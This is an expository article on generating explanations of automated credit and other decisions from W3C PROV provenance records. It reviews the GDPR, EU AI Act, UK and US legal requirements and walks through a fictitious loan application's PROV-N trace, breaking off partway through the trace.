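# Explaining automated decisions from provenance records: the W3C PROV model, legal requirements and the limits of causal explanation

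## Automated decisions, explanations and provenance records

In computing, provenance is a record of the data and steps that produced a piece of information, and of the people, organisations and programs involved. In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published a common format for such records called PROV. Researchers have since used PROV to record decisions that software makes about people, such as decisions on credit or school places, and to generate written explanations from the records. These explanations are more or less useful to the person concerned depending on what that person wants to know.

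### A refused loan

A plant operator in Arizona, who earns $90,000 a year and rents a home, applies for a $35,000 loan over five years to consolidate debts. A computer model trained on the lender's past loans estimates the probability of a charge-off, which means writing off a loan that the borrower is unlikely to repay. The software automatically rejects applications that score above 50 per cent, approves those below 20 per cent and sends the rest to a loan officer. This application scores 35.4 per cent, so it goes to an officer, with a recommendation from the software to approve it. The officer reviews the file and refuses the loan.

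Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Regulatory Requirements on Explanations for Automated Decisions with Provenance*, invented the lender and the applicant, and simulated the officer, to explore what an applicant might want explained in a concrete case. The case is useful partly because "Why did you refuse me?" contains at least two questions.

The applicant may want to know what happened. The lender gave a particular trained model the application form, a credit history from a credit agency and a score from FICO, a company that rates borrowers' creditworthiness. The model's estimate fell between the two thresholds, and an identifiable member of staff made the final decision under the lender's 2019 review policy. Or the applicant may want to know why the model estimated 35.4 per cent rather than, say, 15. At 15 per cent the software would have approved the loan without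 an officer opening the file.

Neither answer can replace the other. Suppose the credit agency had sent the history of a different person with the same name. Tracing the data back to their source could reveal the mistake, but examining only the model would show that it had processed the history correctly. Now suppose that every item was correct. The trace would reveal no errors, and the applicant would still not know whether the size of the loan, the income or something else had pushed the estimate over 20 per cent. In this case, an explanation of the model alone would not fully explain the refusal either, because the model's output came with a recommendation to approve and the officer refused the loan.

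### The main terms

In ordinary speech, an automated decision is one that software makes about a person without anyone weighing the case, as when an online credit card application is refused within seconds. The legal sense is narrower. In its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), reserves the term for decisions that involve no meaningful human participation and have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. Engineers use a broader sense. *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design* (Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues, 2022) defines a decision as any output that a data processing pipeline produces after considering one or more data points. The figure of 35.4 per cent is already a decision under that definition, while even the refusal falls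 outside the legal one if the officer's review was meaningful. Work on provenance mostly follows the broad usage, which causes problems only when a legal duty depends on the narrow one.

Here, a model is a program that has learned its rule for turning inputs into an output from past examples, instead of having the rule written by a programmer. An email spam filter is a familiar example. The decision pipeline includes data collection and preparation, the model, thresholds and other rules, and any human review. School admissions in the UK, where more than a million parents apply for places each year, are an everyday example. Parents list their preferences, each school sets its ranking criteria, a partly automated system matches the two, and a letter goes out. Such a pipeline can run on ranking rules alone, with no learned model.

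In data protection law, the controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, and the data subject is the person the data are about. A supermarket that runs a loyalty card scheme is a controller, and its shoppers are data subjects. The lender and the plant operator are also controllers.

Explanation is the hardest of these words to define. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* begins with a dictionary definition, under which an explanation consists of the "details or reasons" that one person offers to help another understand something. In the Explainability-by-Design paper, Huynh and colleagues add that an explanation should help its recipient understand the decision, or some aspect of how it came about, and where necessary act on it, for instance by contesting it. A mechanic who tells a driver that the car failed its inspection because of worn front tyres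 has given an explanation in this sense, because the driver can check the tyres, dispute the result or replace them. Both definitions are broad. "Details or reasons" covers both the name of the credit agency and the grounds for the score, so a lender can give a true and useful explanation without answering the applicant's question.

Nearly everyone in this field uses the definition of provenance in *PROV-DM*, the specification of PROV's data model (Moreau and Missier, 2013). *PROV-DM* defines provenance as a record of the people, institutions, things and activities involved in producing, influencing or delivering something. Its example is a second-hand car. The makers designed it in Japan, built it in Korea and shipped it to Boston. A customer bought it there and drove it to Cambridge, where an engineer serviced it. A prospective buyer would want to know this history, and so would someone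 checking a web page that reports a traffic violation involving the car, though different parts of the history would matter to each.

### Explaining a pipeline and explaining a model

Most research on explainable artificial intelligence concerns the model, and offers ways to estimate how much each input contributed to a score or to replace an opaque model with one that people can read. The researchers who turned to provenance thought this too narrow. In the loan study, Huynh and colleagues point out that models are "only one step in the pipelines", and that choosing and filtering training data, which may involve a lot of human judgement, can also harm people. The later paper argues that learning which data point caused a model's recommendation may help a data engineer, but is unlikely to help a layperson understand how the lender reached its decision or what to do about it.

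That seems right about some laypeople and some questions, but it is less convincing for an applicant who accepts that the data were correct and wants to do better next time. One reason the ICO gives for providing what it calls a rationale explanation, the "why" of a decision, is that people who find the reasoning sound can use it to change their behaviour and get a better outcome later. The ICO says that to give such an explanation, an organisation needs to know how the model's variables and rules turn inputs into outputs.

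Rationale is one of six types of explanation in the ICO's scheme. Responsibility explanations cover who took part and whom to contact for a review, and data explanations cover which data went into the decision and how. The other three types concern fairness, safety and performance, and impact. The ICO also divides explanations into process-based ones, about how an organisation governs its system, and outcome-based ones, about a particular result. An outcome-based explanation can concern the pipeline as well as the model. For example, which credit file the lender consulted is a fact about the pipeline, but telling the plant operator is outcome-based because it concerns one person's case.

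The ICO's *Task 2*, its advice on preparing data, distinguishes the pipeline from the model. It recommends PROV for tracing a decision back to its input data and finding out who was responsible for each step. It lists data explanations as the main use, with some help for responsibility and for safety and performance explanations, but does not list rationale explanations. To explain the model itself, the ICO tells organisations, "you will need to couple it with another approach", since nobody had yet built explanations of a model from provenance. The advice dates from 2020 and is part of the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Explaining decisions made with AI*, which the ICO placed under review after Parliament changed the law in June 2025.

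### From databases to PLEAD

In art, provenance means the documented history of an object. Computer scientists applied the idea to databases, where work on tracking the sources of data goes back to at least 1990. Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan (2009) recall in *Provenance in Databases* that people had trusted databases because somebody competent was in charge of them, an assumption that failed once data began to circulate online with no one in control.

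The survey by Cheney and colleagues includes an example that shows how exact an answer to "why" can be. An online travel portal keeps one table of agencies and another of tours, and a user asks for every agency that offers boat tours. HarborCruz appears in the result because of its row in the agencies table and the row for its boat tour to Monterey. The survey calls such a set of rows a witness, meaning that the rows are sufficient to guarantee that the answer appears. BayTours runs two boat tours and so has two witnesses, either of which would be enough. The survey calls this why-provenance. It distinguishes this from where-provenance, which identifies the cell from which the query copied a value, and how-provenance, which describes how the rows combined. These exact answers are possible because a database query is a short formal expression whose behaviour anyone can work out by reading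 it, whereas nobody can do this for a complex trained model.

Scientists who ran long computations wanted provenance records for a different reason, which was to be able to repeat their experiments. *The Rationale of PROV* (Moreau, Groth and colleagues, 2015) describes how workflow engines, programs that call each step of an analysis in turn and pass data between them, made recording fairly easy. Because every step went through the engine, developers could add recording in one place. The resulting records, like PROV records today, were graphs whose points were steps and data and whose lines linked each step to its inputs and outputs.

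By 2006 there were many such systems and no common format. Some fifty researchers met in Chicago that May and decided to compare their systems by using each to answer the same questions about a brain-imaging workflow. Sixteen teams took part, or seventeen by a later count. In a second "Provenance Challenge", teams exchanged records with one another. This led to the Open Provenance Model (OPM), first released after a workshop in Salt Lake City in August 2007.

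*The Open Provenance Model Core Specification (v1.1)*, which Moreau, Clifford and colleagues wrote after the third challenge, describes any history in terms of artifacts, processes and agents. For example, John (an agent) bakes (a process) a cake (an artifact) from butter, eggs, sugar and flour (more artifacts). The specification calls the links between these things causal dependencies, but in a deliberately weak sense. Moreau and colleagues considered requiring the recorded factors to be both necessary and sufficient for the result, but gave that up as impractical because one can always name a further factor, such as the electricity supply. They also expected that many systems would have to describe what their components did without detailed knowledge of the dependencies inside them, much as a lender must when it cannot see into its own model.

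The W3C then took over the work, first through an incubator group, whose report Gil, Cheney and colleagues (2010) edited. A formal working group followed, which held 152 teleconferences, exchanged 8,820 public emails and published PROV in April 2013. In PROV, the OPM's artifacts became entities and its processes became activities. Moreau and Missier also wrote of influence, a more cautious term than the OPM's causal dependency. The format is deliberately general. King's College London's *Provenance*, an account of the university's research in this area, reports that more than fifty adopters were on record by November 2020, including the Gazettes, the UK's official journals of public record, and the programme behind the US National Climate Assessment.

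This work first addressed automated decisions in a three-month project by computer scientists at King's, lawyers at the University of Southampton and the ICO. The plant operator's loan example comes from that project. The team held two workshops with ICO experts, sorted the questions that people might ask about a loan decision into thirteen categories, and built an online demonstrator that answers some of them from PROV records. The team reported in 2019, and the ICO cited the work in its guidance the following year.

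A larger project, PLEAD (Provenance-driven and Legally-grounded Explanations for Automated Decisions), began in 2019 with a £600,000 grant from the UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council. Krause (2022), in *Cracking the black box*, lists its partners as Southampton City Council, the credit reference company Experian and the technology firm Roke. The plan covered credit rating, school admissions, and the re-use of data that authorities had obtained under investigatory powers. By the start of its second year, the team was piloting the credit and school scenarios, according to the University of Southampton's *PLEAD*. The project's main product is a method for designing explanations into a system from the outset, together with software to generate them.

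In an article for King's, Krause describes the loan demonstrator's output as readable text that explains why, for instance, the lender has rejected an application. The team's paper on the demonstrator lists among its limitations that the machine-learning algorithm "remains a black-box". Both statements can be true only if "why" means something different in each. This raises the questions of whether an explanation drawn from a provenance record satisfies the laws that oblige a lender to explain its decisions, and whether such a record shows what caused the decision. A lender might meet its legal duty without showing the cause, if the law requires less, or it might establish the cause in a form that no applicant could use and no court would accept.

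## What the law requires an explanation to contain

European data protection law requires "meaningful information about the logic involved", the EU's AI Act requires the "main elements of the decision taken", and American credit law requires the "principal reasons". These are the main laws on explaining loan decisions, and none of them requires a lender to state what caused its decision. Each law covers a different set of decisions, so whether the lender owes the plant operator any explanation depends on where the parties are and how much the loan officer contributed to the decision.

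### The GDPR and the disputed right to explanation

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A controller may still make such decisions if it needs them for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person get a human to intervene, express their point of view and contest the decision.

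Under Article 13, a controller that collects data from a person must tell them at that moment if it uses automated decision-making of the kind Article 22 covers. It must also give them meaningful information about the logic involved, and about the significance and likely consequences for them. Article 14 applies the same duty to data obtained elsewhere, such as from a credit agency's file, and normally sets a limit of one month. Article 15 lets a person ask for this information at any time, including after a refusal, and the controller normally has a month to reply. Article 12 requires the information to be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible, and written in clear and plain language.

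The word "explanation" appears only in the GDPR's preamble. Recital 71 lists a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" among the safeguards that should accompany automated decisions. Recitals help courts interpret the articles but create no duties of their own. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR therefore contained no right to an explanation of a particular decision. On their reading, Articles 13 to 15 required only a general account of how a system works, which a controller could write before deciding any cases. They also noted that during drafting the European Parliament had wanted the right in the binding text, but the final version left it in the preamble.

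Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in the same year that information is meaningful only if the person can do something with it. Someone with a right to contest a decision needs to know the grounds for it. The disagreement mattered because, on the narrow reading, a lender could send every applicant to the same web page.

*The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) reviews this debate and takes the broader view that a controller must say enough for people to understand the reasons, normative basis and logic behind a decision. It also notes that France and Hungary had written an explicit right to explanation into national law, so what the law requires could depend on the country.

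The Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of Europe's data protection authorities, issued guidelines, revised in 2018, that recommended good practice rather than setting legal requirements. It recommended that controllers disclose the categories of data they use and why, how they build a profile and why it is relevant, and how they use it to reach a decision about the person. It also advised that a lender relying on a credit score should be able to explain the score and its rationale.

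### When a score is itself a decision

Lenders often buy credit scores from another company, and it may be unclear which of the two has to explain them. This problem arose in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case, which a German court referred to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

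If that argument had succeeded, nobody would have had to explain the score, because SCHUFA would not have made the decision, and the lender that did generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The CJEU instead held that calculating a score is already an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court's findings, an inadequate score led banks to refuse a loan in almost every case. The judges also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person never invokes it. An agency whose scores lenders follow in this way may therefore score people only if one of the three exceptions applies.

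If the lender in the loan example operated in the EU, its automatic rejections above 50 per cent would clearly fall under Article 22. The plant operator's refusal probably would not, because an officer reviewed the file and went against the software's recommendation, which is hard to describe as drawing strongly on the score. An applicant whom the software rejected outright could therefore demand to know the logic, but a borderline applicant like the plant operator could not rely on the same provision. This is awkward, since the file reached an officer only because of the model's estimate. Articles 13 to 15 require the information "at least" for solely automated decisions, so a lender may give it to both applicants.

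### What meaningful information has to include

The leading case on what an explanation must contain is the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy. Yet the information Dun & Bradstreet later gave CK, including a score, suggested that her credit was very good. The company said it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In 2019 an Austrian court decided that this information was not enough. Dun & Bradstreet supplied nothing more, and the Vienna city authorities, which were responsible for enforcing the ruling, concluded that it had already complied.

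A second Austrian court then had to decide what compliance required, and appointed an expert. The expert said the company should disclose nearly everything CK would need to recalculate her score: the personal data it had used for each factor, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The company should also give her a list of scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

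The CJEU agreed that CK was entitled to more, but disagreed about what she needed. It held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of the result it produced in their case. This largely settles the 2017 argument over whether such a right exists, at least for solely automated decisions. Like Selbst and Powles, the court reasoned that people who do not understand the reasons for a decision cannot properly comment on it or contest it. The controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the specific result, in a way that shows which of their data it used.

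The judges considered that neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because neither is sufficiently concise and intelligible. Complex calculations do not remove a controller's duty to explain. If a lender sent an applicant the whole record of its pipeline, that would probably fail too, because it would be much the same as describing every step.

The CJEU suggested that the Austrian court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result. For example, the company might tell an applicant that her score would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. The suggestion concerns this kind of profiling and does not oblige controllers to provide such an explanation. The judgment also contains no rule on how many factors an explanation must cover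 or how exact its figures must be.

The words "actually applied" matter because the profile that led to the refusal may have differed from the result that the company gave CK. If it did, she could obtain the real profile, and the company would have to explain the difference. A plausible account of how scoring usually works is therefore not enough if something else happened in her case. Checking whether an explanation is true is harder. CK has a right to see her own data and can find errors in them, but the judgment did not adopt the expert's list and gives her no general right to recalculate the score.

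Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secrecy excused it from saying more. According to the CJEU, a company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the individual case. EU law does not allow a statute like Austria's, which excluded access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a business secret. In practice, a company needs to be able to produce a full explanation for a regulator even if the customer sees only part of it.

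### How legal experts judged existing explanations

State and colleagues then asked legal experts whether the explanations that computer scientists already generate would meet the GDPR's requirements. They invented a bank that uses a model to predict a customer's credit risk and grants credit if the risk score is below 0.5. For the model, they trained a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, on a German credit dataset. They showed the experts explanations of its decisions, addressed to an ordinary customer.

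The explanations came from three existing methods. SHAP gives each item of data a positive or negative contribution to the score. DiCE presents altered versions of the application that would have received a different decision. LORE gives a rule that led to the outcome and another that would have changed it. The experts filled in an online questionnaire as if they were the bank's in-house legal adviser, and the researchers then interviewed some of them about their reasoning. This produced nine valid questionnaires and six interviews. The team analysed the answers using grounded theory, in which researchers develop their categories from the material instead of fixing them in advance.

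The experts found the explanations hard to understand and not informative enough. State and colleagues could not conclude that any of the three methods complied with the GDPR. The experts seemed to care most about whether customers could use an explanation to exercise their rights, which is also the test the CJEU applied in CK's case. State and colleagues also discuss how a bank may prefer to reveal less than the customer needs.

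The study had too few participants to show how common these views are among lawyers, and asking them to think like the bank's adviser may have affected their questionnaire answers. The scenario also assumed favourable conditions, in which the bank offered its explanations voluntarily and they were true to the model, whereas CK had received an account that did not seem to match her refusal. Still, the experts had trouble with the explanations even though two of the three methods tell customers how a different outcome could have come about. That is a reason not to read the CJEU's suggestion about different data as approval of any particular method.

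### Proposed changes to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Its version of Article 22 would have listed the conditions under which automated decisions are allowed, instead of beginning with a right not to be subject to them. It would also have made clear that a company can treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

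Member states were less keen on changing the structure of Article 22. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the network of civil liberties groups European Digital Rights (EDRi), reported that the first compromise text in the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, appeared to have dropped those changes. The Council announced an agreed position in *Digital rulebook* (2026) on 21 October. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* described it the next day as the Council's mandate for negotiations with the Parliament and the Commission. Until those negotiations produce a law, Article 22 stands as adopted in 2016.

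The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, covers any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data. Consumers can ask the lender for human intervention, which includes a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment and of the logic and risks of the automated processing. They can also give their view and request a review. The assessment does not have to be fully automated, so the directive would still cover the plant operator after an officer's review, whereas Article 22 probably would not.

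### The AI Act: what applies and what has to wait

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to risk and classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Under the Act, a company that develops such a system or has it developed is the provider. An organisation that uses the system, such as a bank that buys a scoring model, is a deployer.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their life. The logs should help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and let providers and deployers monitor how the system performs. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. Deployers must also tell people when they use a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. The Act does not list explaining a decision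 to an individual among the purposes of the logs. It sets minimum log contents for remote biometric identification but not for credit scoring, so a bank could keep compliant logs that contain too little to reconstruct one applicant's case.

These duties do not yet apply. In July 2026 the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, because the technical standards companies need to comply were late. The regulation moved the start date for Articles 12, 19 and 26 from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. Those uses include credit assessment, as the National Law Review notes.

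The right to explanation in Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the AI Omnibus did not change it. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on a high-risk system's output, if they have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person is entitled to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if a human made the final choice. The article applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so its main use may be in cases like the plant operator's, which fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

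It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The article took effect on 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date, but the rule that classifies systems as high-risk now does not start until December 2027. A bank could argue that no credit model is legally high-risk until then. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the systems listed in Annex III, and that this list already exists.

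Under the transitional rule in the AI Omnibus, the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market before the postponed date only if their design later changes significantly. Public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. Read literally, the rule could leave applicants without the Article 86 right for years if a private bank keeps using an old model. A cautious bank would prepare to answer requests now, although the rule does not clearly require it to.

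Two national courts have asked the CJEU about Article 86. A Bulgarian court, in the *Request for a preliminary ruling from the Sofiyski rayonen sad (Bulgaria)* (2025), asks whether it entitles consumers to learn from a service provider how the provider arrived at a result and what elements it used. The other case, whose questions EU Law Radar reproduces, raises the possibility that no explanation is necessary if an expert has checked the AI's output using professional skill and experience. If the CJEU accepted that, Article 86 would lose much of its value, because knowing that an expert approved a decision is not enough to let a person contest it. Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, wrote in May that neither case could succeed on the basis of Article 86 at that stage, partly because of timing.

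### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK version of Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. They apply to significant decisions taken without meaningful human involvement. When judging whether involvement was meaningful, a controller has to consider how far profiling produced the decision. The articles therefore probably still apply when an officer approves whatever the software recommends.

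British controllers no longer need a contract, a specific law or explicit consent to automate most such decisions, though tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health information. Controllers must have safeguards in place to inform people about decisions taken about them, and to let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Because the information must concern decisions already taken about the individual, a generic notice looks inadequate. But the Act does not list what the information should contain.

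The separate duty to give meaningful information about the logic involved also remains in UK law. British courts may take account of the CJEU's ruling in CK's case, but it does not bind them because it came after the UK had left the EU. A British lender could therefore argue for a narrower reading of the duty, though it would need to answer the objection that people cannot contest a decision they do not understand.

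The ICO's draft guidance on automated decision-making helps clarify when the new rules apply. Its older guidance, written with The Alan Turing Institute, covers the content of explanations in far more detail, but it is under review and is not a statutory code. The six types of explanation it describes are recommendations, so a lender, for example, does not break the law merely by omitting a safety explanation.

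### The United States

American credit law is older and more specific. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses credit, it must either give the reasons in writing or tell the applicant that they can request them within 60 days. The rules apply whether a person or a program made the decision.

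The reasons must be specific and must include the principal ones. A lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or meet its internal standards, so "your estimated risk was 35.4 per cent" would be inadequate. Under the official commentary to Regulation B, the reasons must also accurately describe factors the lender actually considered. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, but the lender must disclose a principal reason even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant, as it might be with the age of a car.

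Regulation B lets a lender name a factor without saying how or why it counted against the applicant. For example, the lender may write "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence". The commentary also lets lenders choose how to identify the main factors in a score. For instance, they can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or for all applicants. Both methods are lawful, even though they can produce different reasons for the same refusal.

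The commentary describes a case almost identical to the plant operator's, in which a score falls in a grey band where the system neither approves nor refuses, and a person then reviews the application and turns it down. The reasons must come from both stages, so the lender in Arizona would have to identify the principal factors in the model's estimate as well as those the officer relied on. The American duty applies whether or not a human took part, so it covers this decision, which Article 22 of the GDPR probably would not.

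In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees Regulation B, stated that a lender must give specific reasons even if its AI model is too complex or opaque to understand. In a second circular, in 2023, it warned lenders not to pick the closest reason from its sample forms if that reason did not reflect what the model had used. If a lender cut someone's credit because of where they shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague a reason.

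These circulars state the bureau's view of the law and do not by themselves bind lenders. The bureau can also withdraw guidance quickly, as it did in May 2025, when it withdrew 67 guidance documents in one notice. A lender should therefore look for its duties in the regulation and the official commentary, whose requirement for specific and accurate reasons long predates the circulars.

If a credit report contributed to the refusal, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to name the agency that supplied the report and tell applicants that they can get a free copy and dispute errors. If the lender used a credit score, it must disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it. Those factors do not replace the reasons for the refusal that Regulation B requires, because an applicant with a good FICO score can still fail the lender's own assessment.

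California's new rules on automated decision-making technology are closer to the European model. They apply when a business uses technology to replace, or substantially replace, human decision-making in significant decisions about matters such as lending, housing, education and employment. Businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. Under the rules, businesses must give notice before using the technology and, with some exceptions, let people opt out. On request, they must explain in plain language why they used the technology, how its logic processed the person's information to produce an output, and how they used that output in the decision. They may withhold trade secrets.

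California's rules do not apply when a person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. The state's privacy statute also exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law covers, which includes much of what banks collect from loan applicants. The rules may therefore matter more to landlords and employers than to lenders.

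### Requirements to test

Together these laws give twelve requirements against which to check an explanation, or the records behind it. Few decisions trigger all of them.

1. When a controller collects personal data, it must tell the person about any solely automated decision-making with significant effects, the logic involved and the likely consequences. If the data come from elsewhere, it normally has at most a month. This comes from Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR.

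2. If the person asks about such a decision, the controller must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to their data to reach the result. Under Article 15 of the GDPR it normally has a month to do so.

3. The explanation must show which of the person's data the controller used. Article 15 also entitles the person to a copy of their data, so that they can check it for errors.

4. The explanation must be concise, accessible and in plain language, as Article 12 of the GDPR requires. After *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a formula or a description of every step is not enough.

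5. The explanation must fit the processing that took place in this case. If the controller has given the person a different result, it must explain the difference.

6. The person must learn enough to express a view and contest the decision, and must be able to obtain human intervention. EU and UK law both require this. Telling the person how different data would have changed the result is one possible way to help.

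7. A controller that wants to withhold trade secrets or other people's data must give the protected information to the regulator or a court, which decides what the person may see.

8. A deployer that bases a significant decision on a high-risk AI system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision on request, even if a human decided. Article 86 of the AI Act contains this duty, though its application before December 2027 is uncertain.

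9. A US lender that refuses credit must give the specific principal reasons in writing, automatically or on request. They must be factors that it actually scored or reviewed. If the score fell in a grey band and an officer then refused the loan, they must come from both stages.

10. A US lender that relied on a credit report must identify the agency, explain how to get a copy and dispute errors, and disclose any credit score it used along with the key factors that lowered it.

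11. From January 2027, a business under California's rules must explain on request how the technology processed the person's information to produce an output, and how the business used that output.

12. Organisations must keep the evidence. The AI Act will require providers and deployers of high-risk credit systems to keep logs for at least six months, from December 2027. Regulation B already requires lenders to keep consumer applications, the information they used to evaluate them and any written reasons for 25 months after notifying the applicant.

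## The PROV data model and a loan decision recorded in it

None of these laws prescribes a format for the evidence an organisation must keep. PROV is one format that can describe a whole pipeline, including the people in it. Dublin Core, which maintains standards for describing data, lists twelve PROV documents dated 30 April 2013. Four are W3C Recommendations, the consortium's term for finished standards. PROV-DM defines the data model, and PROV-N is a human-readable notation for records. PROV-O expresses the model in a language for linked data on the web, and PROV-CONSTRAINTS sets rules for checking that a record is consistent.

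### Entities, activities and agents

An entity is any physical, digital, conceptual or imaginary thing with some fixed aspects. The fixed aspects matter because most things change. Moreau and Missier treat a second-hand car in Boston and the same car in Cambridge as two entities, since the location differs. Likewise, a credit file as it stood in June is one entity and the same file in August is another, so a lender can record which version it consulted even if the agency later corrects an entry.

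An activity happens over a period of time and acts on or with entities. Training a model and reviewing an application are both activities. An agent bears some form of responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity. PROV predefines three kinds of agent: people, organisations and running software. Nothing can be both an entity and an activity, but an agent can also be an entity, so a record can include an agent's own history, such as a program's vendor and earlier versions.

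Seven core relations connect these types.

| Relation | Name in PROV-N | Meaning | Example from the loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | `wasGeneratedBy` | An activity finished producing an entity | The model run produced a recommendation |
| Usage | `used` | An activity began to use an entity | The officer's review used the FICO score |
| Communication | `wasInformedBy` | One activity used something, left unnamed, that another produced | The review used output from the model run |
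| Derivation | `wasDerivedFrom` | An entity came from an earlier one by transformation, update or construction | The model's input figures came from the application |
| Attribution | `wasAttributedTo` | An agent bears some responsibility for an entity | The credit agency supplied the credit history |
| Association | `wasAssociatedWith` | An agent had a role in an activity | Officer 112 carried out the review |
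| Delegation | `actedOnBehalfOf` | One agent acted for another, which keeps some responsibility | A computer ran the model for the lender |

PROV's relations have past-tense names because they describe what happened, and they point backwards, from a result to whatever came before it. Generation is the instant when an entity is complete, and usage is the instant when an activity starts to use an entity. The entity cannot have affected the activity before then.

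PROV deliberately defines responsibility loosely. Moreau and Missier describe a student who acts for a supervisor, who acts for a department chair, who acts for a university. All of them are responsible in some way, but the relation does not specify how much responsibility each one bears. A court dividing blame between a lender and its software supplier would find both names in a PROV record, but not how much of the blame each should bear.

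### The trace of application 48

The plant operator's application is number 48 in the demonstrator that Huynh and colleagues built. All the data are fictitious. The lines below show the published graphs in *PROV-N*, the notation of Moreau and Missier (2013), with the original identifiers but without most of the attributes. The prefix before each colon shows which set of names a term belongs to. For example, PROV's own terms begin with `prov:` and the demonstrator's terms for loans with `ln:`.

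The trace starts with the three inputs and the agents who supplied them.

```
entity(loan:applications/48, [prov:type='ln:LoanApplication',
       ln:attr_loan_amnt=35000, ln:attr_annual_inc=90000])
entity(loan:credit_history/48, [prov:type='ln:CreditReference'])
entity(loan:fico_score/48, [prov:type='ln:FICOScore',
       ln:fico_range_low=700, ln:fico_range_high=704])
wasAttributedTo(loan:applications/48, loan:applicants/48)
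wasAttributedTo(loan:credit_history/48, loan:credit_agency)
wasAttributedTo(loan:fico_score/48, loan:fico)
```

Each `entity` line declares a thing and lists some of its attributes in square brackets. The full credit history, dated 28 June 2019, includes nine open accounts, a first credit line from October 2006 and no bankruptcies. The FICO score is given as a range, 700 to 704, and is dated two days later.

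No line in the published graphs connects the credit history to the applicant. The only sign that they belong together is the number 48 in both names, which a PROV program does not interpret. Every line above would therefore still be true if the agency had sent another person's file by mistake.

The software then turned the inputs into features, the list of figures that the model takes in.

```
entity(py:loan_features/48, [ln:attr_fico_score=702])
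wasDerivedFrom(py:loan_features/48, loan:applications/48)
wasDerivedFrom(py:loan_features/48, loan:credit_history/48)
wasDerivedFrom(py:loan_features/48, loan:fico_score/48)
```

The FICO range became its midpoint, 702, and the income became its logarithm, about 4.95. The features also include an interest rate of 17.09 per cent and a loan grade, D1. Neither appears in the three inputs shown in the published graphs, which give no other source for them. They presumably came from the lender's systems. An applicant might well want to know the source, since a grade already assigned to the loan could strongly affect an estimate of its risk.

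Next comes the model run.

```
activity(ex:classify_loans/48, 2019-07-03T20:53:21.605,
         2019-07-03T20:53:21.611)
used(ex:classify_loans/48, py:loan_features/48, -)
wasAssociatedWith(ex:classify_loans/48, ex:machine/98448dbeddc6,
                  loan:pipeline/1)
actedOnBehalfOf(ex:machine/98448dbeddc6, loan:institution,
                ex:classify_loans/48)
entity(ex:recommendation/48,
       [ln:probability_chargeoff="0.354" %% xsd:double,
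        ln:recommendation='ln:approved'])
wasGeneratedBy(ex:recommendation/48, ex:classify_loans/48, -)
wasDerivedFrom(ex:recommendation/48, py:loan_features/48)
```

The two times are the start and end of the run, which took about six milliseconds. A dash marks a detail the writer left out, here the time of usage or generation. The model presumably recommended approval because a charge-off was less likely than not.

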